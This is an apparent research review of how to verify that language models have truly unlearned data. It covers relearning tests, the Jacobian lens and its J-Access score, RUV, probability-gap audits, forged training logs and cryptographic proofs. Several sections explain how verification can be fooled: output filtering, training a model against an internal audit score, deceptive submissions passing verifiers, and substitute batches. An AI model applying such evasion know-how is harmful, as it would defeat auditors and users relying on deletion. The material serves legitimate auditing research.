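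Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a better design. They randomly split the forgotten facts into two groups, retrain the unlearned model on one group and test it on the other. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the rest. For example, the founding dates of other organisations don't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model gets that question right after retraining on other dates, the answer presumably came from its weights.

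They also give a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original model's weights and U the unlearning method, removal means that the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The condition is that the unlearned weights would differ only by chance if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that the condition fails. Low accuracy suggests that it holds but can't prove it.

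Deeb and Roger tried to remove knowledge from Llama 3 8B using gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Three of their datasets contained knowledge from the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They then retrained the models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. On all three datasets, the unlearned models recovered to at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

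The 88% includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 61.6%, which is about 81% of the way from the 25% expected by guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still have come back. The forgotten dates returned even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%.

The fourth dataset, which paired random names with random birth years, gave a different result. The model had learned these pairs in a short round of fine-tuning. Recovery stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods. Facts learned in a short round of training may therefore be easier to remove, and all of TOFU's facts are learned this way. A method that resists relearning on TOFU could do worse on knowledge from a model's original training, although this comparison includes only one fine-tuned dataset.

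Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge by using it on a model they knew contained some. They trained the first half of the layers on the birthdays, then ran the unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. They acknowledge that the test could still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model, because restoring access to some would then not restore access to the others.

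### The risk of teaching the facts again

The main objection to relearning tests is that retraining may teach the model something it didn't know. An unlearned model could improve just by picking up patterns in TOFU's questions, as Phi-1.5 did in Feng and colleagues' work, and a checker might easily mistake that improvement for recovered knowledge.

The control is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts, and to count only what the unlearned model recovers beyond that. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays. The never-taught model reached at most 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so teaching can't explain the 83% in their hidden-knowledge test. The other three datasets have no such control because there is no version of Llama 3 that never learned those facts. The 88% figure therefore depends on the facts being independent, which is more plausible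 for dates than for whole school subjects.

Researchers have since used the same control on other kinds of model. For image classifiers, *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) separates how much can be recovered in total from how much more can be recovered than from a matched retrained model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the control to models of knowledge graphs, which represent facts as links between entities.

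A model can also relearn faster because it starts closer to the answer. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) examines this possibility in models that had learned facts and partly forgotten them. These models kept their relearning advantage after two adjustments for what they could still show before relearning, but neither adjustment was decisive.

An experiment on speech models gives more direct evidence that traces inside a model cause the faster relearning. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a model that had learned one language and then switched to another relearned its first language faster than control models did. The researchers then swapped groups of layers between this model and one without that history. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the model's advantage the most. However, the researchers had not tried to make the model unlearn its first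 language, and deliberate unlearning might leave different traces.

### The choice of retraining text

A relearning test can also miss knowledge if it uses the wrong text. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, varied how closely the retraining text was related to the forgotten subject, and its results suggested that closer text restored more knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the test stopped. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score at any step, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. For the Harry Potter books, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

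Sentence form mattered more. On TOFU, Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They compared two kinds of retraining data:

- Other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, such as one born in Taipei.

With all three unlearning methods, retraining on name questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on other facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other facts restored none of the names, even though that text contained them, but a few updates on the name questions brought them back. The retraining probably didn't teach the model the names, since the name questions didn't include them and a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is hard to guess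 in full.

Feng and colleagues also found that relearning took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. The apparent recovery depended on the scoring method as well. On WMDP's biology questions, retrained models regained their accuracy when scored on the probability of the answer's letter, but did not recover in the same way when scored on the probability of the answer's text, especially after unlearning with NPO.

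Some newer methods resist relearning better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with its method regained facts more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training, but faster than a retrained model learned them. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports mixed results for a method called JensUn. In one test, a worst-case score rose to 58% after retraining, while in another the model recovered little beyond the facts it had just been given. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that with a later version, JensUn++, forgotten knowledge did not return after training on the retain set. This is promising, but the test should be repeated with retraining text in several forms, given what Yoon and colleagues found.

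### The Jacobian lens

If a relearning test needs the right text, several training runs and a retain-only model, an easier test that predicts its result would be useful. *Measure, Don't Optimize*, published in August 2026 by Song, Liu and colleagues, examines whether hidden states can predict that result.

They used the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic had introduced earlier that year. It works like the logit lens but includes an estimate of the remaining layers' average effect instead of skipping them (*U-Space*, 2026).

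A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry records how much one number in a late hidden state changes when one number in an earlier state changes slightly. For hidden states of 2,048 numbers, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The researchers compute it for many ordinary texts and positions in them, including the effect of one token's state on later tokens, and average the results into a single matrix J_ℓ for each layer ℓ. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

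z_ℓ = W · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, Norm is the model's final normalisation step and W is its output matrix. The lens isn't trained on forget-set answers, so it can't memorise them as a probe can.

The lens can correct for some shifts in how a model represents information. If one layer rotates a fact's representation and later layers rotate it back, J_ℓ includes the second rotation, so the lens can read the fact. The lens will miss the fact if no later layer undoes the rotation.

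The averaging has its own cost. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "historical" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens ignores that direction. A direction that raises the score by 1 in every text has an average effect of 1, and the lens keeps it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens's response to a direction v is a product of three factors:

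‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a is the average size of the effect, ρ_τ measures how steady the effect is over the following tokens, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across texts. The lens therefore favours signals that work the same way everywhere, such as the topic of a document. It may miss a signal that affects the output only in a particular context.

### Access without expression

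Song and colleagues use the lens to compute a score called J-Access. They ask the model questions that point to an author it is supposed to have forgotten, without naming them, and check whether any part of the author's name is among the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens. One appearance at any of the chosen layers and positions counts as access.

The score uses only questions on which the model stays silent, meaning that its reply contains none of the target tokens. Output tests already catch the others. Let A_u be the share of these silent questions on which the lens finds the name in the unlearned model. A_o and A_r are the shares for the original and retain-only models on the same questions. The score is

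J-Access = (A_u − A_r) / (A_o − A_r)

If the lens found the name on 62% of the silent questions in the unlearned model, 80% in the original and 20% in the retain-only model, the score would be (62 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.70. A score of 1 means as much access as in the original model, and 0 means as much as in the retain-only model. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. The retain-only share can be above zero because some name parts are guessable, especially with ten tokens at several layers to choose from.

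Each unlearned model has its own set of silent questions. If a model openly gives half the names, its score comes from the other half, which it may have learned less well. Comparisons between models are therefore less exact than they appear from the formula.

Song and colleagues computed J-Access for 398 unlearned models that Dorna and colleagues had released, all treated to forget TOFU's largest forget set.

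| Method | Models above the retain-only level | Clearly above it, after correction for many tests | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| "I don't know" preference training | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
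| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| All | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

Many models that had passed the output tests were above the retain-only level. The median model had moved less than a third of the way from the original model to the retain-only model.

Results depend on a method's settings as well as on the method itself. UNDIAL's median of 0.88 suggests that it removed little, but one of its configurations had the best depth score in the patching comparison. NPO's median of 0.00 doesn't guarantee the same result for every NPO model, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* describes one that quickly regained its facts.

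The score agrees with the patching scores, and two other checks support it. The lens didn't find the same signal for invented authors the models had never seen, and recomputing the lens after unlearning made little difference.

### Predictions for models and for single facts

For the recovery test, Song and colleagues selected some of these models, covering all eight methods. They retrained each one on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about the rest, as in Deeb and Roger's design. They also retrained the retain-only model in the same way.

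The two measures of recovery are excess revival and steps to recovery. A fact counts as revived if the reply's word overlap with the correct answer rises from below half of the original model's score to at least half. Excess revival is the share of facts revived minus the share revived in the retain-only model. Steps to recovery is the number of training steps until the average probability of the held-out answers reaches half of the original model's.

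| What J-Access predicts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess revival, all retrained models | +0.35 |
| Excess revival, allowing for output forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| Excess revival, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| Excess revival, within each method, using words from the answers as well as names | +0.71 |
| Steps to recovery | −0.70 |
| Excess revival, only models that passed the output test | +0.18 |

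Models with higher access scores recovered more facts, and in fewer steps. This held within each of the eight methods, so the score doesn't just reflect which methods are weak.

The correlation of −0.70, which looks the most impressive, may partly reflect how probable each model found the right answers at the start. A model that already gives them a fairly high probability needs a smaller increase to reach half of the original model's level, and it probably also has a high J-Access. Adjusting for each model's starting probability would show how much of the correlation remains.

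The +0.18 matters most to an auditor, because few people need an internal test for a model that has already failed on its outputs. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 12% for +0.35 and 3% for +0.18. Some of this drop is expected, because models that all passed the same test differ less from one another, but the score is still a weak predictor for those models.

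Song and colleagues tested whether measurements taken before the retraining could separate the facts that returned from those that didn't. For single facts, the score failed almost completely.

| Measurement before retraining | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.582 |
| Best of six membership inference attacks | 0.579 |
| J-Access, using words from the answers | 0.555 |
| Logit lens | 0.548 |
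| J-Access, as specified before the experiment | 0.504 |

The version of the score specified in advance correctly ranked a fact that came back against one that didn't 50.4% of the time, when chance is 50%. Adding J-Access to the output measurements raised their combined AUC by 0.0002. Plain answer probability did slightly better than any reading of the hidden states, but it was also too weak to use.

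Suppose Carmen Montenegro asks whether the deletion of her genre will last. A high J-Access would suggest that the model as a whole is likely to regain forgotten facts, but it would be almost no help in predicting whether her genre will be one of them. SVELA's verifiers, which had a different task, also did little better than guessing on single facts.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval route that many facts share. Retraining on a few authors would then reopen the route, and chance events during retraining would determine which facts return. This fits Deeb and Roger's results, in which training on some facts restored unrelated ones. It also fits *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), which copied hidden states and weights back into unlearned models. The results indicated that unlearning mainly changed how the final layers retrieve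 stored information and left the information itself intact.

The outcome may also be too noisy to predict. Whether one answer crosses a word-overlap threshold after one training run could depend on small differences in wording, which would average out over hundreds of questions. Repeating the retraining with different random seeds would test this. If different facts came back each time, no measurement taken beforehand could reliably identify them. The averaging inside the Jacobian lens might hide signals specific to one person, but it can't be the main problem, because the logit lens and the answer probabilities don't use this averaging and weren't much better.

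### Training a model to score well

If high access is associated with recovery, a developer might try to prevent recovery by training the model for low access. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for J-Access to the unlearning objective. They tested three penalty weights with three random seeds each, and compared the resulting models with models from other methods. In the next table, depth is the patching score, where 1 means the knowledge is erased to the retain-only level.

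| Model | J-Access | Depth | Revival after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| "I don't know" preference training | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.020 |

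The penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but revival rose from 0.283 to 0.387. Depth barely changed, and general ability fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.47. The training seems to have made the names harder to find with the lens without removing what the model needed to recover them. With only three seeds per setting, it is less certain that the penalty increased revival than that it didn't reduce it.

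In models that were not trained to have low J-Access, a low score is still a good sign that the facts will not come back. The deep versions of gradient difference and RMU had very low scores and almost no revival, while the shallow versions had high scores and regained most of their facts. In one comparison, J-Access predicted revival better than depth did. The models without the penalty and those from "I don't know" preference training had similar depth (0.75 and 0.81) but very different J-Access (0.67 and 0.15) and revival (0.283 and 0.020).

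A good depth score doesn't guarantee that knowledge stays forgotten either. The models with a penalty weight of 5 averaged 0.78, just above the threshold suggested in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, yet more than a third of the tested facts came back. No model in this experiment was trained directly against the depth score, so it isn't known whether doing so would make the score misleading in the same way.

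A developer who uses an internal measure during training should therefore use a different one for the final check, along with a relearning test. The same applies to a developer who picks the best of many models by J-Access, although selection optimizes a measure less strongly than training against it does.

### LUNAR and the route around an edit

LUNAR is an unlearning method that retrains a single matrix in the model. The new matrix redirects the hidden states for forget-set questions to a region where the model normally outputs replies such as "I don't know". Because the change is small, the model stays fluent. In its developers' tests, the method withstood several attacks on the model's internals, including the logit lens and quantization.

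Later experiments on a Llama-2-7B treated with LUNAR brought back much of the forgotten material in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model produced many answers and was rewarded for those that resembled the correct one, which it was never shown. The largest changes occurred in layers before the edited matrix, which suggests that the model learned to avoid the redirection and left the edit in place.

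The other attack involved no training. It compared the hidden states for questions the model refused with those for questions it answered, and used the difference to find the edited layer and partly reverse the redirection. This required neither the original model nor advance knowledge of which layer had been edited.

Reinforcement learning may have taught the model the answers again rather than recovered them, because each reward reveals a little about the correct answer. Giving the same rewards to a retain-only model, which was never trained on the forgotten material, would show how much a model can learn that way. Recovering the answers by reversing the redirection is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, since one direction calculated from refusals can hardly contain the details of many separate facts.

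The logit lens may have missed this knowledge because LUNAR had moved the hidden states away from where the lens could read them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the same weakness for methods related to RMU. The logit lens failed to reveal the forgotten knowledge, but fine-tuning on a few relevant examples restored it fully. Fine-tuning on irrelevant examples did not, so someone who used only the lens and irrelevant examples would have wrongly concluded that the models had forgotten.

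## What if the provider controls the evidence?

The checks described so far assume that the provider honestly tried to unlearn and gives the checker the right model. A provider may have reasons to do neither. Unlearning costs money and can damage a model, while a filter that blocks certain answers is cheap. If a chat service stops naming Carmen Montenegro's genre, nobody outside the company can tell whether it changed the model's weights or only filtered the answers.

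A provider can also mislead people with genuine results by publishing only the good ones, as Xue and colleagues warn. The UNDIAL model that did best on depth in the patching comparison did very badly on membership, so its developer could have reported either a success or a failure. Agreeing on the tests before the unlearning starts would prevent this selective reporting, but it doesn't help if the answers are misleading.

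### Answers that pass without any internal change

A provider can make a model pass output-based verification without changing its internal representations. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) demonstrated this on image classifiers in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*. They tested three output verifiers, based on accuracy, membership inference and differences between the original and unlearned models' predictions. On average, the verifiers accepted 97.0% of deceptive submissions for requests to forget a whole class and 97.7% for requests to forget individual images.

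Checking a model's internals doesn't always expose deception. A fourth verifier, which uses gradients, detected 79.6% of deceptive submissions when the model was meant to forget individual images, but only 15.7% when it was meant to forget classes. Gradients depend partly on a model's outputs, so misleading outputs can also distort the result of a gradient test.

### Representation Unlearning Verification

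Zhou and colleagues propose a verifier that looks at the stages before the output. Representation Unlearning Verification, or RUV, runs the original and unlearned models on the forget set and on an equal number of retained examples. When the request concerns individual images, the retained ones come from the same classes. RUV needs the models' intermediate representations but not their weights, their gradients or a retain-only model. It makes four measurements for each image:

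- Activation Route Shift measures how much the set of active units has changed.
- Representation Shift measures how far the direction of the image's vector has turned.
- Neighborhood Persistence Gap measures how many of the image's nearest neighbours in a reference collection have changed.
- Manifold Rank Drop measures whether the image now fits less closely among reference images of its own class, compared with how closely other images fit.

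Any further training changes a model's representations somewhat, so RUV subtracts the average change for the retained images from the average change for the forgotten ones. To test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, it shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" among the images many times and recalculates the difference each time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forgotten images moved by 0.30 on average and the retained ones by 0.10, a difference of 0.20. If the shuffled differences average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the real difference is 4 standard deviations above chance. RUV does this for all four measurements and keeps the second-largest result, so at least two have to show an effect. If the four results were 4.0, 3.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the score would be 3.1. The threshold comes from the second-largest results in the shuffles, so each request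 gets its own threshold.

RUV accepted 98.9% of real unlearning runs for classes and 94.9% for individual images, averaged over three datasets and six unlearning methods. It rejected 99.5% of deceptive submissions for classes and 99.8% for individual images. Without the retained images for comparison, accuracy in one test fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images.

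These accuracies measure how well RUV detects that someone ran an unlearning method, which is easier than detecting whether the information is gone. RUV accepted about 99% of the models treated with SalUn to forget a class, and Zhou and colleagues count all of these acceptances as correct. But SalUn left almost all the information about a forgotten class in a network's layers, as measured by the Information Difference Index. The two results come from separately trained networks, but they suggest that a model can pass RUV while retaining most of the information.

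RUV doesn't accept every change aimed at the forget set. When Zhou and colleagues gave models extra training on the forget-set images with the correct labels, which strengthens the knowledge, RUV rejected 96.8% of these models for classes and 92.9% for individual images. A language model treated with RMU would be a harder case. RMU mainly disturbs the hidden states for forget-set text, which is close to the pattern RUV looks for, but the knowledge can still come back.

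Another experiment tested incomplete deletions. Zhou and colleagues retrained models without only part of the requested data, then audited them for the whole request.

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, classes | Accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

This shows that RUV tracks how much of a request the provider has carried out, but a provider that skipped a quarter of the data would have passed most of these audits.

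RUV in this form also couldn't check the deletion of a single item, such as a phone number. With one forgotten item and one retained item, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so shuffling them could never show that a difference was unlikely to be chance. Three of each give 20 arrangements, just enough for a 5% threshold. The main experiments on individual images removed a tenth of the training set.

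Zhou and colleagues argue that training a model to pass the audit would be difficult, because the provider doesn't see the retained examples or the threshold in advance and would have to coordinate changes to several stages of the model. That seems right for a provider who knows little about the audit. But training against J-Access lowered the J-Access score without making the forgotten facts any harder to recover, so I expect RUV to become less reliable once providers start optimizing for it.

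### The tested model and the deployed one

RUV also assumes that the representations come from the model the provider submitted, and it doesn't check whether the provider deploys that model. Probes, lenses and patching don't check this either. They examine a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, but the public uses a system that may also include hidden instructions, a search tool and filters on questions and answers.

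The submitted checkpoint and the service can differ in either direction. A provider might submit a thoroughly unlearned checkpoint but keep the original model in service, or connect the new model to a database that still contains the deleted phone number. Text tests on the service would find this problem, but internal tests on the checkpoint would miss it. Or the checkpoint might still hold the number while a filter reliably keeps it from users, in which case only the internal tests would find it.

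An auditor could send the same prompts to the checkpoint and the service to find out whether they match. If the service returned token probabilities, comparing those would be much more sensitive than comparing text. The auditor would also need to know about any filters and hidden instructions, since these change the answers even when the weights are identical. With full logits, the auditor could add Finlayson and colleagues' check for model updates, though it misses changes to earlier layers.

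Matching answers also cover only the prompts the auditor sent, on the day of the test. A dishonest provider could recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a different model. To rule this out, the auditor needs some control over the provider's servers or a trustworthy record of what they run. Whether the auditor can get either depends on the legal and technical arrangements for access.

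### Evidence for the auditor, clues for an attacker

In one recent proposal, the unlearned model doesn't write the answers at all. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, start from the complaint that unlearning research gives people no evidence that a provider has honoured their request. They propose a score that compares the probabilities the original and unlearned models give to the same answer:

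G = (1/T) Σ_t [log p_original(y_t) − log p_unlearned(y_t)]

where y_t is the answer's token number t and T is the number of tokens. In the Montenegro example, the probability of "historical fiction" fell from 0.96 to 0.38, so G is 0.93 if we treat the answer as one token. For a retained fact, G should be near zero. They define auditability as the AUC with which G, or one of three similar scores, separates the forget set from the retain set.

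A large gap is good evidence that something changed, but the change may also be visible to outsiders. Tiwary and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who sees only text and tries to tell questions about forgotten authors from similar questions about authors the model never saw. The attacker looks for refusals, negations and repetitive writing. These are some of the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's largest forget set. A privacy score of 1 means the attacker did no better than guessing, and the last column measures how much of the correct answers about retained facts the model still gives.

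| Method | Auditability | Privacy | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| "I don't know" preference training | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The first three methods leave clear evidence for an auditor but also reveal which people asked for deletion. Gradient ascent reveals less about them but leaves almost no evidence. NPO avoids this conflict between auditability and privacy, but the model loses most of what it should have kept. None of the eleven methods did well on all four of forgetting, retention, privacy and auditability.

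The proposed remedy, GapWiden, adds a second stage of training after unlearning. It trains the model until G exceeds a margin of 6 on the forget set, while keeping G near zero on the retain set. This margin makes each token of a forgotten answer about 400 times less likely on average. Tiwary and colleagues apply GapWiden only where the evidence is weak. GapWiden makes the conflict worse. For gradient ascent, the attacker's advantage rose from 0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect separation.

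GapVeil then hides the difference from users. The original model drafts a reply, and GapVeil computes G for it. If the score is too high, the original model writes another draft without the rejected draft's content words, up to three times. With GapVeil, the average privacy score across the eleven methods rose from 0.77 to nearly 1, and the score for retained facts rose from 0.54 to 0.72. But on MUSE-News, where the forget and retain sets share many names and topics, the retained score fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

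The privacy scores are too favorable because they count an attacker who does worse than chance as harmless, even though that attacker could do better than chance by reversing every guess. When Tiwary and colleagues accounted for this, the attacker still had an advantage of 0.11 to 0.15 after GapVeil.

A bigger problem is that the original model, which still contains everything, writes all the replies. The unlearned model only detects which ones need replacing. An auditor could examine the unlearned checkpoint, find it thoroughly altered, and learn very little about the model people are talking to. This is suppression under the definitions used for unlearning methods, no matter how good the audit score is.

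The audit score measures change rather than removal. Refusal training scores nearly 1 in the table, but in one printed example a model trained that way still gave the exact name of a forgotten author's award. GapVeil's replacements can also be false. The original model correctly placed another invented author, Hina Ameen, at the University of Karachi, but the two-stage system answered that she had no ties to any educational institution. A real person who asked for deletion might object to having their information replaced with false claims.

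The provider calculates G, so a user has to trust the provider's figure. An independent auditor with access to both models could also calculate it. But Tiwary and colleagues point out that someone who can query both models can use the same gap to reconstruct the deleted text. They also warn against using GapWiden on openly published models, because the gap it creates could help someone with the weights extract what the provider was supposed to delete.

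### What the final weights can prove

Suppose an auditor has the final weights and knows that the service runs them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights still can't prove that the provider trained the model without the deleted data.

At each training step, the developer takes a batch of examples, computes the change that each would make to the weights and applies the average. Different batches can produce the same average change. In a model with a single weight, two documents that would move it by 2 and 4 give an average of 3, and so do two others that would move it by 1 and 5. Nobody can tell from the new weight which pair the developer used.

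Real models have far more weights, so an exact match is much harder to find, but large batches make near matches common. If σ² is the total variance of the changes from single examples, the chance that a batch's average lies at least ε away from the overall mean is at most

σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Two batches within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. A provider could therefore have trained on someone's data and still have a plausible account of the same training run that omits the data.

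This also undermines a natural check on the process, which is to ask for a training log with the saved weights and the batch used at each step. An auditor can repeat any step and see whether it produces the next set of weights. Rounding varies slightly between runs, so the auditor has to accept small errors, and a false log could stay within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues tried making such a log for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the altered steps differed from the real ones by only about 10⁻⁶.

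Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, not of the weights it produces. This follows if a model counts as unlearned whenever some sequence of permitted batches could have produced it. The retain-only standard is stricter because it compares a model with those that ordinary retraining tends to produce. They answer that a provider could also choose how often it samples each batch so that the whole range of outcomes matches. That training would no longer be ordinary, but an auditor would have to inspect the procedure to discover this, which supports their conclusion.

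Internal tests are still useful despite this argument. The argument concerns whether the provider used certain data, while a probe or a patching test measures what the model still contains. If a model prints a woman's ten-digit phone number, she has good reason to complain, whatever is in the training log.

### Replies about the size of the errors

In the main reply, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) accept the theory but dispute that existing false logs would fool anyone. They measured how much honest recalculations differ and compared this with the errors in falsified steps. When every example in a batch had to be replaced, the falsified steps were off by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at two common levels of numerical precision, and by about 100 times at a third, called bfloat16. An auditor who has measured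 the honest error can easily detect discrepancies of that size.

Setting the limit is harder when the auditor has different equipment. Suliman and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on one graphics processor and repeated the steps on the same one or a different one. The largest errors were roughly these:

| Software setting | Same processor | Different processor |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the fastest calculation method each time | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
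| Always uses the same method | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

An auditor who allowed an error of only 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest log from another kind of processor, but allowing 10⁻⁶ would mean accepting errors about as large as those in Thudi and colleagues' altered steps. Earlier work by Baluta and colleagues required zero error, which is possible if the auditor has the original hardware and software. Suliman and colleagues consider this requirement generally unrealistic, though perhaps necessary for uses such as medical models.

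The reply is weakest when only one example in a large batch must be deleted, which is the kind of deletion that matters most with language models. The other examples hide most of the difference, and in some bfloat16 tests the falsified steps were as close as honest ones. Developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16 with very large batches. The largest network in these experiments had 5.7 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Llama-2-7B, so we don't know how the comparison would turn out at that size. However, the example would usually appear in the log several times, and the errors varied widely during training, so a provider would have to be lucky each time.

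*The Measure of Deception* (2025) studies the same question mathematically and also finds basic limits on how well such substitutions can work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that the substitute batch doesn't have to be the same size as the original, which gives a dishonest provider more options than the earlier experiments allowed.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines unlearning using a test of statistical independence on the model's outputs. This replaces the comparison with a retrained model, which an auditor usually can't make. Under certain conditions, passing the test implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense. The test would help an auditor who has no retain-only model, but the provider may control the outputs it relies on.

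### Proofs about the process

If neither outputs nor weights can show whether the model has forgotten the data, the provider can try to prove that it carried out the deletion correctly. Some methods require preparation before training. For example, a data owner can add a watermark or an unusual marker to the data and later check whether the model still responds to it. But the response comes through the provider's service, so the provider could suppress it like any other answer.

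Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, offer stronger evidence. They let one party convince another that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. *zkUnlearner* applies them to unlearning, so a provider could prove it had followed the agreed procedure while keeping its weights and training data secret. An auditor wouldn't have to allow for rounding errors, because the proof covers the exact calculation.

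A correct calculation can still use dishonestly chosen data. When Thudi and colleagues recommended such proofs, they warned that a provider could pick a substitute batch and then truthfully prove that it had trained on it. They suggested restricting where the data may come from. *zkUnlearner* defends against two known ways of finding substitutes, but may not stop new ones. One of the known methods manipulates the random choice of batches, and the other swaps each deleted example for its closest neighbour in the same class.

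Thudi and colleagues expected that checking a whole training run would be too expensive for an ordinary user and suggested that a regulator could do it on users' behalf. The provider also has to plan for the proof by keeping records and using a compatible training method. A company that trained its model without those records can't produce a proof of that training later.

How much a proof shows also depends on the procedure. If the provider proves that it retrained from scratch without the forget set, and the proof rules out substitute data, the result is a retain-only model by definition. A proof that the provider ran 50 steps of gradient ascent shows only that the steps took place. The auditor would still need relearning tests and internal measurements to find out whether they removed anything.

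Even a perfect proof of retraining covers only the new model. The proof could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the new weights so that an auditor could recognise them later. Someone would still have to check that the public service uses those weights and that the provider has not kept a copy of the old ones.

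## What does access to the internals cost, and who can get it?

Researchers who compare verifiers on *TOFU* have access to the unlearned model, the original, a retain-only model and all the correct answers. Outside a benchmark, the provider holds most of these, and the retain-only model usually doesn't exist. How hard a check is to run therefore depends less on whether it uses outputs or internals than on which of these things it needs.

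### What each verifier needs

| Verifier | Access to the unlearned model | Original model | Retain-only model | Forgotten examples to train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Text | No | To subtract lucky guesses | No |
| Truth ratio, membership scores | Probabilities for a supplied answer | No | To show what score to expect | No |
| Tiwary and colleagues' probability gap | Probabilities for a supplied answer | Yes | No | No |
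| SVELA's baseline and Eraserhead | Full logits | No | No | Yes |
| Trained probe | Hidden states | No | As a control | Yes |
| Logit lens comparison, activation patching | Hidden states | Yes | For the full score | No |
| J-Access | Hidden states | Yes | Yes | No |
| RUV (image classifiers) | Intermediate representations | Yes | No | No |
| Relearning test | Ability to train it | To put recovery on a scale | As a control | Usually |

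The retain-only model is by far the most expensive item, because making one means retraining from scratch, and a provider that had paid for that could deploy the result. This expense applies to output checks too. A checker can compute 12 of the 16 output measures compared in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* without a retain-only model, but the results may mean little without one for comparison. For example, NPO's leak rate under repeated sampling looked much less serious when compared with the retain-only model's.

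Output checks may also need labelled examples of forgotten facts. The logits-only baseline that Savelli and colleagues built for SVELA needed them. A provider could take these examples from its past deletions, but if those deletions had failed, a classifier trained on them would learn to label failed deletions as forgotten. The provider could instead add facts about invented people to the training data and make the model unlearn them later, but it would have to plan this before training starts.

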